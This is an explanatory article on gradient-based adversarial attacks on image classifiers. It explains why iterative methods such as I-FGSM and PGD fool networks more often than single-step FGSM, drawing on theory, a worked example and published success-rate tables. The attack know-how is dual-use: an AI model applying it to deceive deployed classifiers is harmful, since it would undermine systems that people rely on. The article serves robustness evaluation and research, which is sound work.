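# Why iterative gradient attacks on neural networks beat single-step attacks, even under tighter limits

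## Adversarial attacks as constrained optimisation

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input so that the model gets it wrong. The input is usually an image to be classified. The attacker adds a faint pattern, called the perturbation and written δ, to a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network now gives it a different label. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

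The most effective attacks compute the perturbation from the network's gradients. A single-step attack computes one gradient and moves once. An iterative attack moves a little, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Iterative attacks usually fool the network on more inputs, so regularly that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the comparison among its basic sanity tests for an experiment. Iterative attacks can also be more successful when limited to smaller changes to the input than single-step attacks, which is harder to explain. Writing the attack as an optimisation problem makes both facts easier to understand.

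### The loss and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values, and outputs a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label y. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

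Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, so *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits them from its notation. The attacker differentiates the same loss with respect to the input. This gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), contains one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, also computes this one.

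The gradient is useful because a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations found by optimisation, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

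### The attacker's problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in a form that covers most earlier attacks:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

The feasible set S contains all the perturbations the attacker may use. The input, label and weights are fixed, so the attacker chooses only δ. For images, every pixel value in x + δ must also stay within its valid range.

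If one feasible set lies entirely inside another, the highest loss in the tighter set cannot exceed the highest loss in the larger one. A perfect attacker therefore never gains from tighter limits. But the loss of a neural network is a complicated function of δ with many local maxima, and computing the true maximum is usually intractable. The optimisation gap is the difference between the highest loss in the feasible set and the loss that an attack reaches. If an attack with looser limits reaches a lower loss than an attack with tighter ones, it must have left a larger gap.

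The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is also only a proxy for that. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A loss above ln 10 (about 2.3) means the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class must be more probable. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. An attack can therefore succeed despite a large optimisation gap, or fail even after increasing the loss many times over.

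Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls these minimum-norm attacks, to distinguish them from fixed-budget attacks, which maximise the loss within a set limit. If the smallest perturbation that fools the network on some image has size 3, a fixed-budget attack on that image can succeed only if the limit is at least 3.

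The attacker's problem is also part of adversarial training, a common defence in which developers train a network on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ is the network's weights and E is the average over the data. The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting average loss.

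### Norms and pixel scales

Defining the feasible set requires a way to measure the size of a perturbation. If an attack changes the pixel values of a three-pixel grey image from 100, 150 and 200 to 102, 149 and 202, the perturbation is δ = (2, −1, 2).

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, here 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, here √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

The radius ε is the largest perturbation size allowed, measured in the norm the experimenter chooses. A perturbation δ can be within an ℓ∞ radius of 2 but exceed an ℓ2 radius of 2.

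With three pixels, the ℓ∞ feasible set is a cube centred on the image. Its corners are the perturbations that change every value by exactly plus or minus ε, such as (2, −2, 2) when ε is 2. The ℓ2 set is a ball. A ball of radius 2 fits inside this cube, so it is the tighter set. A ball of radius 3 contains (3, 0, 0), which the cube excludes, but leaves out the corner (2, 2, 2), whose length is about 3.5. Neither of those two sets is tighter than the other, so radii in different norms can't be compared directly. The mismatch grows with the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ℓ2 length of a corner is about 388 times ε.

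Radii are also easy to misread because some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. A radius of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) always uses the 0 to 255 scale, with radii from 2 to 16 in its main tests. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attacks handwritten digits with a radius of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is about 64 of the 255 levels. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with a radius of only 0.375/255. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change that small, because the format rounds pixel values to whole levels.

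Limits of this kind are a poor match for real attackers, who may be free to crop an image or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the limits because they are precise, and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this a very strong assumption and explains that it is made to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the source, and uses it against another, the target. The attacker is then maximising the source's loss. Closing the optimisation gap on the source does not guarantee a higher loss on the target, so an attack that is excellent in the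 white-box setting can be mediocre in transfer.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label t and usually lowers L(x + δ, t) instead of raising L(x + δ, y). The difference matters most on ImageNet, a photograph collection with many similar classes. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack there may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, so they also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

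### Where the main attacks came from

NIST traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and found them in deep networks using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needed a lot of computation. Biggio and colleagues independently developed gradient-based attacks the same year. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues repeated that step many times at a smaller size, in what is called the basic iterative method, or I-FGSM. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues argued for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes similar steps from random starting points and projects the result back onto the feasible set. The same year, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues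 introduced MI-FGSM, which adds a running sum of past gradients, chiefly to improve transfer. They won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

### Counting successes

The success rate of an attack is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies after the attack, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate at a given radius, which works as long as both figures cover the whole test set. Often they don't, because some researchers count only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that the convention varies from paper to paper.

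An attack's success rate can differ considerably depending on whether it is measured over all images or only those the network originally classified correctly. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack changes 40 of those to a wrong label. The success rate is 50% among the correctly classified images and 60% over all 100, assuming the 20 images that were already misclassified stay wrong. Robust accuracy is 40%.

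Each robust accuracy figure also applies to only one radius, ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for plotting robust accuracy against ε, because two networks' curves can cross. When they changed the radius from its usual value on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

### Three meanings of "strong"

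Researchers call an attack strong for different reasons. It may have a large feasible set, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 16 levels is stronger than one who can change it by 4. It may search its feasible set well, leaving only a small optimisation gap. Cinà and colleagues try to isolate this with a score called optimality, which compares the perturbations an attack finds with the smallest that any attack in their collection found for the same inputs. Or it may have a high success rate. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) uses "stronger" in this sense, for attacks that produce a lower robust accuracy.

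Mądry and colleagues use "strong" in different senses within one paper. Their "strong adversarial examples" fool a model with high confidence and need only a small perturbation, which is nearly the opposite of having a large feasible set. When they call PGD the strongest attack that uses local gradient information, they are describing how well it searches.

The three can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 100 images correctly, and three attacks try to fool it under ℓ∞ limits on the 0 to 255 scale.

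| Attack | Radius | Images with an adversarial example within the radius | Images fooled | Share of the possible successes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crude step | 8 | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| Careful search | 4 | 70 | 65 | 93% |
| Exhaustive search | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The crude step has the largest feasible set. The exhaustive search misses nothing in its feasible set, but that set is so small that the search fools the network on only ten images. The careful search has the highest success rate, even with half the radius of the crude step, because the smaller radius puts 20 images out of reach while the crude step misses 40 of the images it could have changed.

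### Why a failed attack proves little

A single adversarial example proves that the network is vulnerable at that input and radius. A failed attack does not prove that the network is robust there, because another attack, or the same one with a different step size or starting points, might succeed. Robust accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Running more attacks, and counting an input as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

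The bound can be very loose. Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image networks with PGD, counting only images that each network had classified correctly before the attack. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the images survived a 10-step attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps at the same radius. For another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, the survival rate fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 networks, the survival rate at 10 steps had essentially no rank correlation with the later drop (−0.006), so it could not be used to predict which networks would lose the most under a longer attack. Stopping early does save computation, since the 200-step attack took 41 GPU-hours across all the networks and the 10-step attack took about 2.

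Scionis and colleagues point out that the standard evaluation does not show whether high robust accuracy comes from a good defence or a poor attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) mentions 13 defences whose robustness was overestimated even though they came out after guidelines for proper testing.

Planting an adversarial example provides a partial check on an attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a copy of the defended network that is as similar as possible to the original but has a known adversarial example within the radius, then running the same attack on the copy. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the real network is poor evidence of robustness. Even if it finds the example, there may be others that are harder to find. Only a mathematical proof can rule those out, and only for the inputs it covers.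 Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that such proofs were often computationally intractable even for networks of modest size.

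## Single-step attacks and the linear assumption

The single-step attack FGSM approximates the loss around the image as linear, then uses a short formula to find the point in the feasible set where this approximation is highest. How well FGSM does on the true loss depends on how close to linear that loss is.

### Deriving the single step

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) at the original image. For a small perturbation δ,

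L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all the pixel values. Only g·δ depends on the perturbation, so maximising the approximate loss means maximising g·δ.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, whatever the attacker does to the other pixel values. The attacker can therefore maximise each term gᵢδᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|. Putting the coordinates together gives

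δ = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Unless some entries are zero, this perturbation is a corner of the feasible set. If a three-pixel image has the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε is 2, FGSM adds (2, −2, 2) and the predicted gain is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The third pixel moves as far as the first although its gradient is five times smaller, because under an ℓ∞ limit there is nothing to gain by holding it back.

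Under an ℓ2 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂. In the three-pixel example, the step is about (1.83, −0.73, 0.37) and the predicted gain is about 1.10. Kurakin and colleagues tested this attack along with several other single-step variants, including one that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, using the signs of that class's gradient.

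### When one step is optimal

FGSM finds the true maximum if the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the feasible set. Let δ* be FGSM's perturbation and δ any other perturbation in the set. The feasible set is a cube, so the straight line from x + δ to x + δ* stays inside it. Along this line, the loss changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the local gradient and (δ* − δ). This rate is never negative, because the local gradient is a positive multiple of g, the gradient at x, and g·δ* is at least as large as g·δ. The loss at x + δ* is therefore at least as high as at x + δ.

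This proof still holds if the gradient's length varies from point to point, so the loss need not be linear. For an ℓ∞ limit, the gradient's direction may vary too, as long as none of its entries changes sign, because each pixel's best value then stays at the same end of its range. An iterative sign attack on such a loss would compute the same signs at every step and reach the same corner as FGSM.

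Binary logistic regression meets the condition. With labels y = ±1, weights w and a constant b, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and the gradient with respect to x is

−y·w / (1 + exp(y(w·x + b)))

Moving x changes the denominator, which is a positive number, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction, which is always that of −y·w. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with a radius of 0.25. Since FGSM is exact here, no other attack with that radius could have raised the error further.

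The condition fails even for a linear model with three or more classes. In softmax regression, each class's score is a linear function of x, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. When an attack moves probability from one wrong class to another, it changes those weights and therefore the gradient's direction. Computing the gradient a second time can therefore help even on a model with no hidden layers.

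### How tiny changes add up

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. A common guess at the time was that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused these examples.

Their argument starts from a single linear score w·x. FGSM changes it by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn if there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε as n grows, but its effect on the score increases in proportion to n.

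A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing each value by one level out of 255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class in a two-class model, a probability of 95% for that class would fall to about 5%. Choosing each direction at random would typically shift the score by only 0.015, which is 388 times less, because most of the changes cancel out. The probability would then move by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

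The example favors the attacker by holding the weights fixed as n grows. Common initialization methods make a network's weights smaller when there are more inputs, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The effect then grows with √n instead of n, but still without limit.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks by pointing out that designers deliberately choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is exactly a linear function plus a constant.

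Their evidence was mostly that FGSM worked. With a radius of 0.25, it made a maxout network, another piecewise linear design, misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also moved one digit steadily along its FGSM direction and found that the scores of all ten classes followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. By contrast, a shallow RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point, had an error rate of 55.4% and an average confidence of only 1.2% when it was wrong.

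These results fit the linear explanation, but they could also occur without it. For FGSM to succeed, the loss has to rise enough between the original image and the corner. This can happen even if the gradient changes a great deal along the path, provided the average slope is upward.

### Theorems for random networks

Mathematicians have since proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights, which networks have before training. Their theorems apply to a network with a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class, and use the ℓ2 norm to measure perturbations.

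A random linear function shows how large a step to expect. Let f(x) = w·x, where w points in a random direction in d dimensions. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so |w·x| is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step along w changes f by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so a step of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough to reverse the sign of f. For the 224 by 224 image, this is 1/388 of the image's length, or about 0.26%. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) explain in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a much shorter step would almost never suffice for a random linear function.

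Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step of about this length also works on random networks with one hidden layer. They scale the input so that ‖x‖ = √d, which makes the required length roughly constant. They then show that, with high probability:

- |f(x)| is no larger than a constant.
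- The length of the gradient is at least a constant.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

A simple lemma shows that if the gradient changes by at most a fraction ρ of its original length along the step, the actual change in f differs from the linear prediction by at most the same fraction. In the proof, the step is long enough for the predicted change to be at least ten times |f(x)|, and ρ is at most a tenth, so the sign of f must flip. In experiments with random inputs, one step flipped the sign in all 10,000 samples once the input dimension and the width of the hidden layer were both above 50.

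Later work extended these results to more kinds of networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered any fixed number of layers, although the constant in their bound on the step length grows exponentially with depth. They also showed that depth must be limited, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of d computes an almost constant function, which has no sign change nearby. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel then showed that a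 single gradient step finds them with probability at least 0.95.

| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat larger than d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, any fixed depth | No layer extremely narrow compared with the widest |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, two or more layers | Width grows with d, at any rate; almost any common activation function |
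| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU; width does not grow much between layers |

The theorems cover steps along the gradient, while FGSM steps along the signs of its entries. This difference probably matters little, because Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random two-layer network behaves almost like a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. For such a vector, a sign step achieves about 80% of the linear gain of a gradient step with the same ℓ2 length.

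A more important limit is that the theorems don't show that the attack is optimal. Montanari and Wu need f to be nearly linear only along the line that the attack follows. This is enough to prove that the step flips the prediction, but another perturbation of the same size might change the output much more.

### Why trained networks can differ

The proofs assume the weights are independent random numbers, but training makes the weights depend on the data. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

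*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to trained networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The networks have one hidden layer of m units, and each unit's weight vector stays within a constant multiple of 1/√m of its starting point. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and many proofs about deep learning assume it. A single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d still flips the prediction, regardless of the training algorithm.

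Their experiments also suggest where the result stops holding. They used adversarial training with PGD to teach small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and after every update they pulled the weights back to within a chosen distance of their starting values. They scaled the images to length 1 and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. When the weights could move less than about 25/√m, robust accuracy quickly fell to zero. When they could move slightly further, the networks withstood the attack completely. The task was easy, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail for a trained network. Bubeck and colleagues point out that some trained networks also withstand one gradient step but not several.

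In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity in trained networks directly. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one linear region of a network into another. They applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM version, using images on which FGSM had succeeded. The line crossed many regions, whereas both ends would lie in the same region if the linear explanation were exactly right. For a normally trained network on handwritten digits, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

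Neighbouring regions could have almost identical slopes, so besides counting regions, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250% of the size of the original gradient. A few images with very small original gradients could have raised this average, so the difference may have been smaller for a typical image. The researchers had selected images on which FGSM fooled the network, so the attack evidently can succeed without an accurate linear approximation.

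### FGSM's early results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had already published figures in 2016 that are hard to reconcile with a linear loss. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended network that classified about 78% of clean ImageNet images correctly. FGSM raised its error rate to between 63% and 69% for radii from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. These rates cover all images, including the 22% or so that the network already got wrong. If those stayed wrong, FGSM fooled roughly 53% to 60% of the rest.

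The radius and the gain predicted by the linear approximation both grew sixteenfold over this range, but the error rate hardly changed. In a linear two-class model, each correctly classified image has a threshold radius beyond which FGSM always succeeds. Such a model could produce the ImageNet figures only if almost no image had a threshold between 2 and 32 and nearly a third of all images had one above 32. More likely, the loss stopped rising somewhere along the FGSM direction for many images.

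The single step towards the least likely class gave an even clearer sign of this. Accuracy under that attack was 30.8% at a radius of 2, 27.2% at 8 and 29.5% at 16. Doubling the radius from 8 to 16 made the attack slightly less effective, although the direction of the step was the same.

FGSM eventually reduced accuracy to almost zero, at a radius of 128. Kurakin and colleagues suggest this happened because the perturbation was so strong that people could not recognise the images either. If so, FGSM's improvement at very large radii had little to do with the gradient pointing in a good direction.

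### Nearly linear over what distance?

Iterative attacks usually do better than single-step attacks, which counts against the linear explanation. If networks are nearly linear, the gradient should be almost the same at the second point as at the first, and recomputing it should gain the attack nothing.

A network can be nearly linear only over a limited distance. The lemma from the random-network proofs makes this precise. Suppose that everywhere within an ℓ2 radius ε, the gradient differs from its value g at the original input by at most ρ‖g‖₂. A single step then raises the loss by at least (1 − ρ)ε‖g‖₂, and no perturbation within that radius can raise it by more than (1 + ρ)ε‖g‖₂. If ρ is 0.1, one step achieves at least about 82% of the highest possible gain, so further gradients can add little. If ρ is 1 or more, the lemma no longer guarantees any gain. Enlarging the radius cannot reduce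 ρ, because it only adds points at which the gradient might differ from g.

The theorems involve much shorter steps than the ImageNet experiments. For a 224 by 224 image, the step needed for a random network is about 0.26% of the image's length. If the image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, an FGSM step with a radius of 16/255 is about 12.5% of the image's length, nearly fifty times as long. A loss that is almost linear over the short step may be far from linear over the long one, in which case the gradient at the original image poorly predicts how the loss changes along most of the path.

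## Iterative attacks and what each new gradient adds

Each step of an iterative attack relies on the linear approximation only over the step size α, which is usually a small fraction of the radius ε.

### The update rule

I-FGSM starts from the original image, so δ₀ = 0, and applies the same update T times:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y)))

Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD uses this update too, but it usually starts from a random point in the feasible set.

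The attack computes the gradient at the current altered image, x + δₜ, instead of at the original x. The gradient is the only part of the update that adds new information about the network. It also accounts for nearly all the computation, because each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass.

Taking the sign of the gradient makes each step a small FGSM step, which is the best step of size α if the loss is linear over that distance. It also keeps the steps from shrinking. When a network is very confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and a step proportional to it would hardly change the image. Mądry and colleagues used sign steps because they make the step size easier to choose.

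An attack that uses sign steps may never settle, even if the loss has only one peak. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that a sign step is the same as an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel value has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. Near a smooth peak of the loss, an ordinary gradient step shrinks because the gradient does, but a sign step stays the same size and can jump over the peak.

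Clipping moves each pixel value to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and within the valid range. If a pixel was originally 250 and ε is 8, it may take any value from 242 to 255, so a step to 257 is clipped to 255. Because each pixel value has its own range, clipping them one by one gives the nearest point in the whole feasible set, which is the projection in projected gradient descent (PGD).

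### Step size and reach

Dong and colleagues set the step size α to ε/T, the radius divided by the number of steps. With a radius of 16 and ten steps, α is 1.6, so the attack cannot change a pixel value by more than 16. It therefore doesn't need to clip to the radius, although it must still keep pixel values valid. But a pixel value changes by the full 16 only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If one step goes the other way, the total change is 12.8.

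A larger α lets a pixel value turn back and still reach the edge, but it makes clipping necessary. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses PGD with α = 2.5ε/T, which is ε/4 for ten steps. A pixel starting from its original value could then move the wrong way for three steps, come back in three, and reach the opposite edge in the last four. Crossing the whole range from −ε to ε takes eight steps, so the attack can get from any starting point to any corner.

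Reach matters more with a random start. If α = ε/T, a pixel that starts 0.5ε below its original value can't end more than 0.5ε above it. Tao and colleagues used this step size for both I-FGSM and PGD, which adds a random start. They ran ten steps with a radius of 8/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks in their study classified correctly. I-FGSM fooled a ResNet-34 on 99.6% of the images and PGD on 98.7%. The difference is only nine images and may be due to chance, but it is consistent with PGD's shorter reach.

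Attackers start at random mainly because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found sharp local curvature around the original images in some defended networks, and proposed a small random first step to escape it. Different starting points can also lead to different local maxima, so attackers often restart PGD several times from new random points and count the attack as a success if any run fools the network. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on four datasets, for both vision transformers and CLIP models, which match images with text.

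### A worked example

A made-up loss with only two inputs shows what the extra gradients can add:

L(u, v) = u − 2u² + 0.5v

The attack starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 0, and succeeds if the loss exceeds 0.3. The gradient is (1 − 4u, 0.5), which is (1, 0.5) at the start. Both components are positive, so FGSM increases u and v by the same amount.

With ε = 1, FGSM ends at (1, 1), where the loss is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, lower than at the start. With ε = 0.6, it ends at (0.6, 0.6), where the loss is higher, at 0.6 − 0.72 + 0.3 = 0.18, but the attack still fails.

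FGSM fails at every radius, even with the best step length. It can reach only points of the form (t, t), where the loss is 1.5t − 2t². This is highest at t = 0.375, where it is about 0.281. Stepping along the gradient itself instead of its signs is worse, with a maximum loss of about 0.195.

I-FGSM with ε = 0.6 and three steps of α = 0.2 succeeds:

| Step | Gradient at the current point | Signs | New point | New loss |
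|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | +, + | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.22 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.5) | +, + | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.5) | −, + | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.42 |

The highest possible loss with ε = 0.6 is 0.425, at (0.25, 0.6). I-FGSM's optimisation gap is therefore 0.005, while FGSM's is 0.245 at the same radius and 1.125 at radius 1.

For any v, the loss is highest at u = 0.25, but it keeps rising as v increases. A good attack has to bring u back toward 0.25 while v keeps increasing. FGSM can't do this because it moves u and v by the same amount in a single step, and a step short enough for u is too short for v.

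The first gradient would also be (1, 0.5) if the loss were u + 0.5v, and for that loss FGSM's corner would be the best point. An attacker who has only the gradient at the start cannot tell that loss from the actual one. The second gradient shows that the slope in u has fallen from 1 to 0.2, and the third shows that it is negative.

Further steps of the same size would not help. A fourth step would move to (0.4, 0.8), which clipping returns to (0.4, 0.6), and the loss would fall to 0.38. The fifth would go back to (0.2, 0.6), and the attack would then alternate between these two points. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that PGD often ends in such a cycle when it fails to fool a real network, although some cycles have four or more points. Fixed-step PGD uses only the gradient at its current point, so once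 it returns to an earlier point it must repeat the same steps. Stopping the attack at the first repeat cut the number of gradients by up to 96% without changing the measured robust accuracy. On two of the 12 networks the reduction was less than 2%, because PGD rarely began to cycle within the 1,000 steps allowed. Other attacks, including the one in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), shrink the step as they go.

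### White-box results

Dong and colleagues made the best-known measurements on undefended ImageNet networks in 2017. They chose 1,000 images, each from a different category, that all the networks in their study classified correctly. They attacked four undefended networks with a radius of 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and ran I-FGSM for ten steps.

| Network | FGSM success rate | I-FGSM success rate |
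|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% |

FGSM left 277 of the 1,000 images correctly classified by Inception v3, and I-FGSM left none. FGSM therefore missed an adversarial example within the radius for each of those 277 images. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, had nearly the same success rates as I-FGSM in this test.

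The iterative attack's advantage doesn't depend on the sign function. Dong and colleagues also took steps along the gradient itself under an ℓ2 limit, attacking six networks at once. A single step succeeded on 47% to 54% of images, depending on which six networks they used, while the iterative version succeeded on at least 99%. In another test, they varied the ℓ∞ radius from 1 to 40 on Inception v3 and gave I-FGSM one step per unit of radius. I-FGSM's success rate soon reached 100%, while FGSM's fell at large radii.

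Extra gradients can also produce a perturbation very different from the single-step one. Tramèr and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on an undefended Inception v3 and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.13 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). If both perturbations changed every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, they would move about 57% of the values in the same direction, compared with 50% by chance. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so based on that gradient alone, they should have lowered the loss.

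The gap is smaller on networks trained to resist attacks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 using PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8. It correctly classified 87.3% of test images when they were clean, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. These figures cover the whole test set, including images the network got wrong without an attack. FGSM, which uses one gradient, caused about three quarters of the drop in accuracy that 20-step PGD did.

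More recent networks show much the same pattern. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10 with a radius of 8/255 and PGD steps of ε/10. The table gives accuracy for some of these networks with standard adversarial training, before the paper's own defence was added. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small images with 100 and 200 classes, respectively.

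| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.04% | 56.96% | 49.12% | 47.51% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.57% | 60.12% | 51.58% | 49.83% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.71% | 31.59% | 26.53% | 25.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.78% | 26.25% | 22.84% | 22.13% |

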